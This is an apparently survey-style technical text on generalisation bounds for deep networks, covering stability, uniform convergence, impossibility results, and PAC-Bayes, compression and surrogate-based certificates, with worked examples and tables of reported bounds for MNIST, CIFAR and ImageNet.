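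Choosing the checkpoint with the best test result makes the gap look smaller than it is, for the same reason that the best of 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers looks better than chance. If 200 checkpoints each had a true error of 14% and independent test noise, the bias would be almost 1 percentage point. Real checkpoints share most of their mistakes, so the bias is smaller.

Choosing among bounds has a similar effect. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that searching over settings and reporting the smallest upper bound can invalidate the stated confidence. Dividing δ among the choices fixes this and raises the bound only slightly, as it does for checkpoints along a run. With 50,000 examples, covering 200 epochs of each of 100 training settings raises the confidence term of Chen and colleagues from 0.037 to 0.048.

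Chen and colleagues define their kernel for a training time fixed in advance, so their theorem does not directly cover a run that stops when the training error first reaches zero. Here too, a union bound over all possible stopping times restores the guarantee.

The choice of epoch can change how loose a valid bound looks. Suppose the gap in error rate stops growing at epoch 30. With L = 10, η = 0.1 and batch size 1, the convex stability bound is 600 at that epoch and 4,000 at epoch 200, so its ratio to the gap grows nearly sevenfold while the network's accuracy stays the same. Marking the first epoch with zero training error, as Bartlett and colleagues do, gives readers a common reference point for comparing runs.

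### A protocol and its cost

A fair comparison needs a few decisions before training and some extra measurements afterwards:

1. Choose the loss, its cap, the checkpoints, the stopping rule and δ in advance, and divide δ among all the checkpoints and settings that the comparison will include.
2. Measure the gap that the theorem limits. For a bound on the expected gap, average over independent training sets. For a noisy network, measure the noisy network.
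3. Evaluate every term, with its constants and a proved upper limit on each maximum. If any term is missing or estimated from a sample, call the result a generalisation measure and not a bound.
4. Put the bound and the gap on the same axis without rescaling, add a line for the loss of random guessing, and state the ratio at each checkpoint. If the constant is unknown, fit one factor on some runs and test it on others.
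5. Show the sampling error of the test loss, and include a simple rising quantity, such as the number of steps, to see whether the bound follows the gap any better.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. The table gives rough figures for a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with batches of 128. One training run computes 2.5 million example gradients (gradients of the loss on one image).

| Quantity | Extra work, in training runs |
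|---|---|
| Spectral norms of the layers, once per epoch | close to 0 |
| Gradient norm of every example, once per epoch | about 1 |
| Γ for SGD, with every example at every batch | about 390 |
| Average gap over ten independent training sets | 9, and ten times the data |
| Loss difference Δ from 100 retrained copies | about 100 |

Computing Γ exactly for SGD takes a lot of computation because its formula sums over all 50,000 examples at every batch, while each training step uses only 128. Measuring the norms once per epoch takes far less computation but gives only an estimate. Bounds based on mutual information can also require retraining. For its linear classifier, *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* trains the model twice for each pair of examples it samples.

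On larger datasets, even an estimate that gives no guarantee can take almost as much computation as training. For ResNet50 on all of ImageNet, the lower estimate of the input Lipschitz constant needs about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimated that one checkpoint would take almost as much computation as a full training run, so they used a subset of 200,000 images and only a few checkpoints.

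## What exactly solved problems and impossibility proofs show

Exactly solved problems let us see which step of a proof adds the most looseness, which helps in judging whether a better proof could tighten the bound. Measuring the looseness alone does not show this. Impossibility proofs show that no bound of a certain kind can be tight, however it is derived.

### Two possible examples

Yang and Chaudhari solve a problem in which the distribution contains only two examples, each with probability one half. The two inputs are perpendicular unit vectors. A linear model starts from zero weights and learns the labels, say +1 and −1, by gradient flow on half the squared error.

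Because the inputs are perpendicular, training on one example does not change the prediction for the other. If the training set contains both, the model ends up fitting both and the gap is zero. The gap is positive only if all n draws produce the same example, which happens with probability 2 × 2^(−n). The model then predicts 0 for the example it never saw. That costs a loss of 1/2 on half of the distribution, so the gap is 1/4 and

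$$\text{expected gap}=2\times 2^{-n}\times\frac14=\frac{2^{-n}}{2}.$$

With ten training examples this is about 0.0005, and 99.8% of training sets have no gap. Yang and Chaudhari compare the rate with the rates of two standard kinds of bound. The figures below ignore constants.

| Quantity | Rate | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 2^(−n) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Information-theoretic bound | 1/n | 0.1 | 0.05 |
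| Norm-based bound | 1/√n | 0.32 | 0.22 |

With n = 10 examples, the information-theoretic rate is about 100 times too large and the norm-based rate about 320 times too large. With n = 20, the factors are about 50,000 and 230,000.

The norm-based bound is loose because it covers every weight vector up to the length of the trained one, √2. One of these predicts the first example correctly and outputs 0 for the second. Its population loss is 0.25, but its training loss depends on how often each example was drawn, and with ten draws it typically varies by about 0.08. This variation shrinks only as 1/√n, so no bound that holds for the whole class can shrink faster. Training finds the one model that fits both examples, and that model's training loss doesn't depend on how often each was drawn.

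The information-theoretic rate comes from Yang and Chaudhari's own adaptation to gradient flow, which sums the spread of the gradients over the run. It omits the contraction in their differential equation, through which the shared examples pull neighbouring runs together. Including the contraction gives the correct rate of 2^(−n).

Omitting it does more damage in their other solved problem, linear regression with p independent Gaussian features and n examples. If both numbers are large, their ratio r = p/n is below 1 and the labels contain noise of variance σ², the gap after long training is

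$$\frac{\sigma^2\,r\,(2-r)}{2\,(1-r)}.$$

The gap is 0.11σ² at r = 0.1, 0.75σ² at r = 0.5 and 4.95σ² at r = 0.9. The model has too few weights to fit all the noise, so the gradients of single examples never vanish. At r = 0.5 the perturbation settles at 0.25σ² per unit of time and the contraction settles at 1/3. Dividing the perturbation by the contraction gives the correct gap of 0.75σ². Without the contraction, the estimate would grow by 25σ² for each additional 100 units of training time, even though the gap has stopped growing.

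### Looseness that better proofs have removed

Successive proofs greatly improved the high-probability generalisation bound for uniformly stable algorithms without any new assumption. The bounds below apply to an ε-uniformly stable algorithm with losses between 0 and 1, and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Proof | Bound on the gap | n = 50,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | (ε + 1/n)√n | 2.2 |
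| *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* | √(ε + 1/n) | 0.10 |
| Later work, by 2020 | ε + 1/√n | 0.014 |

The oldest bound was vacuous here, and the newest is about 150 times smaller. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) proved a lower bound that matches the newest bound up to logarithmic factors. A tighter bound for a particular algorithm therefore needs a smaller ε or some further property of that algorithm.

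Uniform convergence has reached the same point. For classifiers with two labels, the relevant quantity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best general guarantee limits the gap to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

times a constant, and some distributions really produce gaps of that size. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, proved the counterpart for real-valued functions such as losses. There d depends on a chosen scale. It is the largest number of inputs at which functions in the class can lie half the scale above or below fixed thresholds in every combination. Earlier proofs either lost a constant factor in the scale or needed extra logarithmic factors in the number of examples. The new one avoids both losses, and a matching lower bound shows that it cannot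 improve in general.

This leaves little to gain from the general theorem for neural networks. A network that can fit any labels on its training inputs has a VC dimension of at least n, so the formula gives at least 1. The remaining looseness comes from the class to which theorists apply the theorem and from requiring it to hold for every distribution.

### A training set and its mirror image

Uniform convergence can fail even when the class is shrunk as far as possible. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for a class containing only the classifiers that gradient descent finds on one particular distribution, all of which have tiny test error.

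In their construction, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input consists of a short signal, which gives away the label, and a long vector of noise:

$$x=(2y\,u,\;\xi),\qquad \|u\|^2=\frac1n,\qquad \xi\sim N\!\left(0,\tfrac{32}{D}I_D\right).$$

The D noise coordinates far outnumber the training examples, and the noise vector has a squared length of about 32. The classifier is linear, starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase y times its output. The learned weights are therefore

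$$w=\Big(2n\,u,\;\; y_1\xi_1+y_2\xi_2+\dots+y_n\xi_n\Big).$$

The signal adds 2n × 2 × ‖u‖² = 4 to the score of the correct label on every example. The contribution of the noise depends on whether the weights already contain that example's noise vector. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the scores are:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | correct |
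| Fresh | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 | wrong for 0.004% |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

Reversing every noise vector in the training set S, while keeping the labels and signals, gives a mirrored set S′. The learned classifier misclassifies every example in S′. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a training set as S.

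A uniform convergence bound with δ = 0.05 may ignore 5% of training sets, but they must be the same 5% for every classifier in the class. The mirror images of these sets make up at most another 5%, so for at least 90% of training sets S, the bound ignores neither S nor its mirror image S′. The classifier learned from such an S is almost always right on fresh data but always wrong on S′, so its population error and its error on S′ differ by almost 1. Because the bound must hold for every classifier in the class on every training set it doesn't ignore, it must be almost 1 too. Shrinking the class further would exclude classifiers that training finds.

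An ordinary norm-based bound does no better on this problem. The weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. Before constants, the bound is the product of the two lengths divided by the margin times √n. This equals 0.94 and does not shrink as n grows.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network had to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, an input lay on. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which gives a dataset as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in it. Near each training point, the learned boundary bulges past both spheres, but near new points it usually runs between them.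 They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities, which weaken uniform convergence bounds without making predictions worse.

Algorithmic stability, by contrast, easily explains why the linear classifier performs well. Leaving one example out of training lowers that example's score from about 36 to about 4, which still classifies it correctly. By the exact identity behind stability bounds, the expected gap is then about as small as the 0.004% error on fresh data. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest stability as an alternative, and note that their result does not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

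### Does the failure matter?

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that Nagarajan and Kolter's construction involves a classifier with low test error but high error on an unlucky sample. They consider this case harmless, because a theorem that guarantees good performance only has to rule out classifiers with low training error and high test error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit both kinds of difference. They argue that existing techniques are two-sided, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one-sided form, are at least as large as the two-sided limit.

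The objection is logically correct, but Bartlett and Long go on to prove a failure in the harmful direction. They study linear regression with more features than examples, where the least-norm interpolant is the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. Although it fits the noise in the labels, it can predict almost as well as the best possible model. Their theorem is about the excess risk, which is the population loss minus the lowest achievable population loss.

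The proof compares two situations that lead to the same learned function. For example, suppose 10,000 examples are drawn at random, with replacement, from a list of 10,000 possible inputs. About 6,300 inputs appear at least once, and about 3,700 appear exactly once. The interpolant reproduces the noisy label of each input that appears once. If the label noise has variance σ², the interpolant's squared error on a new label for such an input averages 2σ², compared with σ² for the best model. These inputs make up about 37% of the list, so the excess risk is at least 0.37σ².

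When an input appears several times, the interpolant depends only on the average of its labels, so 6,300 distinct inputs with suitably averaged labels would give the same function. Those inputs could equally have come from a Gaussian distribution, under which no training input ever occurs again and the fitted noise adds almost no test error. The excess risk is then at most of order 1/√n. A bound that depends only on the learned function, the number of examples and δ cannot distinguish the two situations. If it is valid for the list, it must be too large for the Gaussian distribution by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows.

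Because the two samples differ in size, the theorem also requires that the bound not grow too fast as data are added. Bounds that fall with more data meet this condition. The spectral bounds that grew as n^0.68 in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments also meet it if they grow no faster than that, since doubling the data then multiplies them by only 1.6. The theorem does not apply to two kinds of bound. One uses the training inputs themselves, where repeated inputs would be visible. The other assumes more about the distribution, for example that the inputs are Gaussian.

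*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) shows a related limitation of margin bounds that divide a constant by some power of the margin. On a family of linear problems with many more dimensions than examples, these bounds stay above a fixed constant for almost half of all training sets, even when the classifier has nearly the largest margin possible.

### Bounding a substitute instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned predictor h and apply it to a substitute Q instead. For any Q, the expected gap of h splits into three parts:

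$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(h)-R_S(h)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(h)-R(Q)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R(Q)-R_S(Q)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R_S(Q)-R_S(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part, the gap of the substitute. Other arguments can handle the remaining two.

For least-norm regression, Q is the interpolant of the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Under conditions that make overfitting harmless, the first part of the gap, which measures the damage from fitting noise, and the middle part both tend to zero. The last part, the training loss of Q on the noisy labels, tends to σ². The sum therefore tends to σ², which is the correct gap for an interpolant with no training loss and nearly optimal predictions.

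Their other example imitates Nagarajan and Kolter's construction. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label indicates whether ones or zeros are more common. The learned classifier is wrong only on the opposites of its training inputs, where every bit is reversed. With 40 bits and 50,000 training examples, its population error is below 0.00001%. But the best uniform bound over the classifiers the learning algorithm could produce is at least 0.998, because the set of all opposites, which the classifier gets entirely wrong, is as likely a training set as the original.

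The substitute replaces the first k bits of every training input with random bits. It rarely misclassifies the opposites of the training inputs, because the random bits seldom match the original ones. With k = 25, the resulting bound on the original classifier's gap is about 0.01.

Negrea and colleagues therefore show that uniform convergence can be a useful step in a proof even where it fails as a complete explanation. But someone has to find a substitute for each problem. This is easy in both examples because they know the distribution exactly. They also point out that a badly chosen substitute can make the argument circular. If Q keeps all the information in the training set, it is h itself, and if it keeps none, the last part of the sum is the gap to be bounded.

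### One bound for every algorithm and distribution

The results so far concern particular techniques. In their 2024 paper, Gastpar and colleagues consider every bound that can be computed from the training set and the learned function. They call such a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the population loss for every learning algorithm and every distribution, and they prove that no uniformly tight bound exists in the overparameterised setting. They define a setting as overparameterised when n examples are too few for any algorithm to learn every distribution in a given collection, whatever the number of weights.

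The main case starts from d inputs that are all equally likely, and a class of functions that can label them in every possible way. The true labelling is one of these, chosen at random, and the training set has at most d/2 examples. Consider two ways in which a learner might arrive at a labelling that fits the training data:

- It always returns one fixed labelling if that labelling fits, and the fixed labelling happens to be the true one. Its error is zero.
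- It picks at random among all the labellings that fit. It is wrong on about half of the inputs outside the training set, and these are at least half of all inputs, so its error is at least about 25%.

Someone who has only the training set and the learned labelling cannot tell which of these happened, so any estimate must be off by at least 12.5 points in one of the two cases. In general, with n training examples and d possible inputs, the unavoidable error is (d − n)/(4d), which rises to 22.5 points when n is a tenth of d. Gastpar and colleagues stress that this applies even to a uniform distribution over a fixed collection of natural images, if nothing is assumed about how the images relate to their labels.

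The fixed learner is an easy case if we know how it works, because its labelling doesn't depend on the data and its training error is therefore a fair estimate of its test error. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also consider bounds that use a complete description of the algorithm. They prove that, even with this information, no bound can be tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns certain parts of a rich class well.

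One impossibility proof uses parity functions, which output whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so a learned parity function has an error of either 0 or 50% if the true function is also a parity function. With fewer examples than bits, several parity functions fit the data. An algorithm that favours some of them has no error if the true function is one of those, and an error of 50% otherwise. For a natural family of such algorithms, every estimator misses the true error by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 14% on some distribution. In a version with 11 labels, estimates can miss by 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time, while choosing between the two possible errors by coin flip would fail 50% of the time.

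These theorems show that a bound must be loose for some combinations of algorithm and distribution, but they don't show that SGD on photographs is one of them. They also don't cover test sets, which supply data that the bound does not use. A bound can still be tight if its assumptions exclude the difficult distributions or the algorithms that learn the critical parts of the class. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly with every new bound.

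They also acknowledge disagreement about what the theorems imply for existing bounds. One can argue that uniform tightness is unimportant because anyone can evaluate a bound on a trained network and see whether it is tight. This argument is strong when the goal is to certify a particular network, but weaker when a formula is supposed to explain generalisation everywhere, as most norm-based bounds were meant to do.

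Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, asked which algorithms have bounds that are tight on average over a fixed family of distributions. Algorithms whose loss changes little when the training set changes have such bounds, but algorithms whose preferences among solutions make them unstable do not. In slides on the paper, Gastpar and colleagues show why a good estimator of the population loss is enough to give a tight bound. If the estimator is within ε of the population loss with high probability, adding ε to it gives a valid bound that exceeds the loss by at most 2ε.

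### Gradient descent on convex losses

Convex losses make it possible to check how much stability arguments themselves overestimate. For SGD, the bound by Hardt and colleagues is 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes. Let each example be a number x, equal to +L or −L with equal probability, and let the loss be −wx. The population loss is zero for every weight w. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches w = (η₁ + … + η_T)x̄, where x̄ is the average of the training examples, so the training loss is −wx̄ and

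$$\text{expected gap}=\left(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T\right)\mathbb{E}\,\bar x^2=\frac{L^2}{n}\left(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T\right).$$

This is exactly half of the bound. So no proof from the same assumptions can improve the bound for all convex losses by more than a factor of two, and in some problems the quantity it bounds does grow with training time. Smaller bounds need further assumptions. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) assumes that some model fits the data almost perfectly and that small losses imply small gradients. Its stability bounds shrink as the optimisation error falls. The second assumption fails in this example because the gradient has length L everywhere.

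Information-theoretic bounds are looser than stability bounds on convex problems, because weights can contain a lot of information about the data that has no effect on the gap. Suppose that x has 10,000 coordinates of +0.01 or −0.01 and that the loss is c − w·x, where c is 0 or 1 with equal probability and does not depend on the weights. With 100 examples and step sizes that sum to 1, the expected gap is 0.01 and the stability bound is 0.02. But each weight determines how many of the 100 signs in its coordinate were positive, which is about 3 nats of information. The total is about 30,000 nats, and the standard inequality gives a bound of 12.

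In this example, imagining noise added to the weights, as Neu and colleagues do, removes almost all of the bound's excess. Noise with standard deviation 1 on every weight leaves the average loss unchanged, because the loss is linear, and reduces the information to 0.005 nats. The noise also makes the loss vary more between examples, but the bound still falls to about 0.011, compared with a true gap of 0.01.

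That repair does not always work. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* cites two papers from 2023 on the limits of such bounds in convex optimisation. Haghifam and colleagues construct convex problems in which gradient descent achieves the best possible rate, an excess loss of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions, but none of the main information-theoretic and PAC-Bayes bounds can establish this rate. They also prove that adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help. Livni shows that an algorithm that comes close to the lowest population loss must, on some convex problems, reveal an amount of information that grows with the dimension.

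Stability bounds avoid this difficulty when the losses are smooth. If the step sizes sum to √n, the stability bound is 2L²/√n in any dimension, and the optimisation error also falls as 1/√n. The 2023 results concern worst cases, so they are consistent with the close information-theoretic bound that Peng and colleagues found for ResNet-18.

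## Bounds that come close to the test error, and what they cost

The impossibility theorems still allow a tight bound for one trained network on one dataset, and certificates are meant to provide one. A certificate depends on how far training moved the network from a choice made before seeing the data, or on how often networks err and disagree on examples they did not train on. Its proof does not multiply spectral norms or take the largest gradient over the whole weight space, steps that make other bounds loose. The best certificates for CIFAR-10 are within about 10 percentage points of the test error, but most of them apply to an altered copy of the network, or need extra data or extra training runs.

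### The PAC-Bayes inequality

In a PAC-Bayes bound, let P be the prior, which the user fixes before seeing the data, and Q the learned distribution from which the randomised network draws its weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, a version that Bazinet and colleagues trace to McAllester (2003) and Maurer (2004) holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,R(w)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,R_S(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

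KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the bounds for noisy training. If P and Q are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 for every weight, and their centres are 10 apart, the divergence is 5,000 nats. For 50,000 examples, the second term is then 0.22. Doubling the noise halves this term to 0.11, but noisier weights also make more mistakes on the training data. The bound adds the training error to the second term, so an optimiser can search for the Q that minimises the sum.

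The square root is loose when training errors are rare, for the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality is looser than the binomial calculation for a test set. A tighter version uses the divergence between two error rates:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The bound is then the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most c, where q is the training error and c is the numerator under the square root, divided by n. With no training errors and c = 0.01, this gives a bound of 1.0%, while the square-root form gives 7.1%.

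### Randomised networks

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for deep networks in 2017. As Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) describe in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, the method started from weights found by SGD and searched around them for a distribution that covered many low-loss networks. The bound was 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2017 result as a bound of about 17% for a test error of about 2.5%, which makes the bound roughly seven times the error.

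In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a bound of 21.7% on the test error for all ten MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10 the same method gave a bound of 90.0%, the error rate of random guessing. Training the prior on part of the data lowered the bounds to 1.5% and 16.7%.

Noise in the weights lowers accuracy partly because some layers tolerate it badly. Göring and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%. When they ignored the final layer and classified each image by the labels of the training images with the most similar features, the noisy network still reached 84%. The noise had damaged the features less than the final layer's use of them, but a PAC-Bayes certificate for noisy weights has to count all the mistakes that the noise causes.

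### Networks that fit in a small file

A guarantee for a single network needs a Q that puts all its probability on that network. The divergence is then ln(1/P(w)), the quantity in Langford's unequal division of δ. If a code fixed in advance describes the network in l bits, the prior can give it a probability of roughly 2 to the power −l, and

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;l\ln 2+2\ln l .$$

The number of weights no longer matters, only the length of the shortest description that someone finds.

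In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet networks. They describe the bounds as "far from tight" and say that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size they had reached. The tighter formula above gives a bound of about 32% for such a network, which supports this.

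Lotfi and colleagues came much closer to that size. They do not train all D weights freely. They fix the random initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix with D rows and only d columns, and train a short vector v of d numbers:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Mv .$$

They then round each entry of v to one of a few learned values and store the result with a code that uses fewer bits for common values. Suppose v has 1,000 entries, each rounded to one of seven values, and the code uses an average of 2 bits per entry. Storing the seven values and their frequencies adds about 180 bits, for a total of 2,184 bits, or 273 bytes. On the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, the square-root formula gives a complexity term of 0.11. If the network makes no training errors, the tighter formula gives 0.025.

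The best MNIST network took 0.38 KB and had a bound of 11.6%. The table shows the bounds at 95% confidence, with the best earlier results for a prior fixed before seeing any data:

| Dataset | Earlier best, prior fixed in advance | New bound, prior fixed in advance | New bound, prior learned from part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 46.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
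| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues compressed a small vision transformer to 46.3 KB, about 1.5 times Zhou and colleagues' target. But the bound is 93.5%, far above the 32% that the target was meant to give. By the square-root formula, a 46.3 KB description adds about 32 points, so the compressed network must have lost most of its accuracy and get about 60% or more of its training images wrong.

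Pretraining helps because the code then needs to describe only the change from the pretrained weights. Starting from an ImageNet network reduced the bound on CIFAR-10 test error from 58.2% to 35.1%. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning, because the pretrained weights are treated as fixed in advance.

### Language models

Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds in 2024 to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They capped the models' cross-entropy with the smoothing that Bazinet and colleagues later used for image classifiers. With the same amount of smoothing, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a cap of 17.7, compared with a loss of 10.8 for uniform guessing. The cap would multiply the complexity term by about 17.7.

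The 2024 method keeps descriptions short by fine-tuning a model through a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, and compressing only the adapter. A later paper from the group treats each token as a data point, which makes n far larger. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, these results include non-vacuous bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, but the bounds are for compressed versions of the models, and nothing limits how much a compressed model differs from the original.

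### A prior learned from part of the data

A prior may depend on data that the bound does not use, so one can train on part of the training set, centre the prior on the result, and compute the bound on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues lowered their CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6% this way.

Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that this improvement explains nothing. The bound accounts only for learning that happens after the prior is fixed, and an optimiser can do all the learning before then. They found that the divergence between prior and posterior then drops almost to zero, which leaves a bound close to Hoeffding's inequality for a network tested on held-out images. They computed a held-out bound of this kind for a network trained on a fraction of the data, and it was as tight as or tighter than the data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds of earlier papers.

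In recent certificates too, the network learns little after pretraining. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained a ResNet18 on 60% or 70% of the training set, then added noise to its weights. The divergence was 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits, for a network with millions of weights. When they used compression instead, everything the network learned after pretraining could be described in about 30 bytes, and the network had hardly improved, if at all.

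This also affects Wilson's reply to the random-label experiment. The 16.6% bound he cites for CIFAR-10 uses a learned prior, so most of its tightness comes from held-out images. The bound for the whole of training is 58.2%. That is still non-vacuous and rises to 100% for random labels, so his logical point holds, though the bound is much looser.

### Certifying a network through a surrogate

None of these bounds covers the network that people would actually use. Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee to it from a surrogate, a second network that is easier to certify. The target network f can be wrong on an image only if the surrogate h is wrong there or the two networks disagree, so

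$$R(f)\;\le\;R(h)+\Pr\big[f(x)\ne h(x)\big].$$

Measuring disagreement requires images that f did not see in training, but they don't need labels. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the training data for this.

The experiments used several surrogates for the same two target models, a small convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5% and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. All bounds hold with 99% confidence.

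| How the surrogate gets its guarantee | Bound, MNIST | Bound, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Randomised weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Short description of the weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Rebuilt from selected training examples | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| No surrogate: a norm-based bound on the target | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

Pick-To-Learn, which selects examples, relies on sample compression. If a few training examples are enough to rebuild the model, the rest act almost like a test set, apart from a correction for having chosen which examples to keep. The random subset needs no such correction. Its result, 17.4%, is the tightest and comes from an ordinary held-out test of the surrogate, so it contains no complexity term.

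Part of the difference between 17.4% and 5.8% would remain even with unlimited data. If the target f is wrong on 5.8% of images and the surrogate h on 10%, they must disagree on at least 4.2%, so the sum of h's error and the disagreement is at least 14.2%. The bound counts the surrogate's extra mistakes twice, once as errors and once as disagreements. It can only be tight if the surrogate is about as accurate as the target, in which case the surrogate is also a good network with a good guarantee.

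For two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the surrogate learned partly from the target's own predictions on unlabelled reviews. The bound then has to hold for every possible surrogate, so the length of the surrogate's description appears twice in the bound. The loss lies between 0 and 0.18, and always predicting 50% gives 0.08. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2 the bound was 0.152 and the test loss was 0.010. The GPT-2 bound is non-vacuous only in the weaker sense that it is below the maximum loss, because always predicting 50% gives a lower loss than the bound. Bazinet and colleagues also bounded both models' error rates, and these bounds were below the 50% error rate of random guessing.

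### Nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer

Göring and colleagues use a surrogate classifier that needs no training of its own. They take the vector that a network computes for each image just before its final layer, 512 numbers for ResNet-18, and classify a new image by a vote among the k training images with the closest vectors. If this classifier has a low error, images of the same class lie close together in the last hidden layer.

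To certify a network trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, they split the images into five folds of 10,000. For each fold, they train another network with the same recipe on the other 40,000 images and measure three rates:

1. the share of the held-out fold that the nearest-neighbour classifier gets wrong;
2. the share of that fold on which the nearest-neighbour classifier and the fold's own network disagree;
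3. the share of unlabelled images, in practice the test images, on which the fold's network and the full network disagree.

If the full network misclassifies an image, at least one of these three events must have occurred, because otherwise the full network, the fold network, the neighbours and the correct label would all agree. The sum of the three probabilities is therefore an upper bound on the full network's error rate. Göring and colleagues apply the tighter formula to each rate, correct for having tried seven values of k and five folds, and report the smallest sum. The third rate is an empirical version of algorithmic stability, so it needs no Lipschitz constant or assumption about the optimiser.

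| Network | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 bound | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.6% | 95.5% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Small vision transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% | 37.1% | 99.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 21.2% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 19.4% | 44.6% |

For the transformer on CIFAR-100, the three terms are all large (43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%), so the network has neither clean clusters nor stable predictions. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues report 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. These add up to 8.7% instead of 12.4%, so the breakdown either leaves out the confidence margins or contains an error.

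They describe their CIFAR-100 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones they know of for unmodified networks. For that dataset, their comparison lists only the 94.6% bound from Lotfi and colleagues and omits the 44.4% bound that the same 2022 paper obtained with a learned prior. The omitted bound is for a compressed network, but it is the fairer comparison because, like theirs, it relies on held-out images.

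The nearest-neighbour step does not make the certificate tighter. The fold network's own error can be measured from the labels of the held-out fold, and it can never exceed the sum of the first two rates. Using that error instead would give a smaller bound, and the calculation would be the same as Bazinet and colleagues' with a random subset. The 13.0% probably beats their 17.4% for other reasons, such as better training recipes and a confidence level of 95% instead of 99%. The first two terms are useful for understanding the network.

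### Frozen features

The certificate is simpler if the features come from a model trained on other data. It then applies directly to the nearest-neighbour classifier, and only the first term remains. Göring and colleagues used features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and split each target dataset into 80% for the neighbours and 20% for evaluation.

| Dataset | Nearest-neighbour error | Bound |
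|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected images) | 37.5% | 43.0% |

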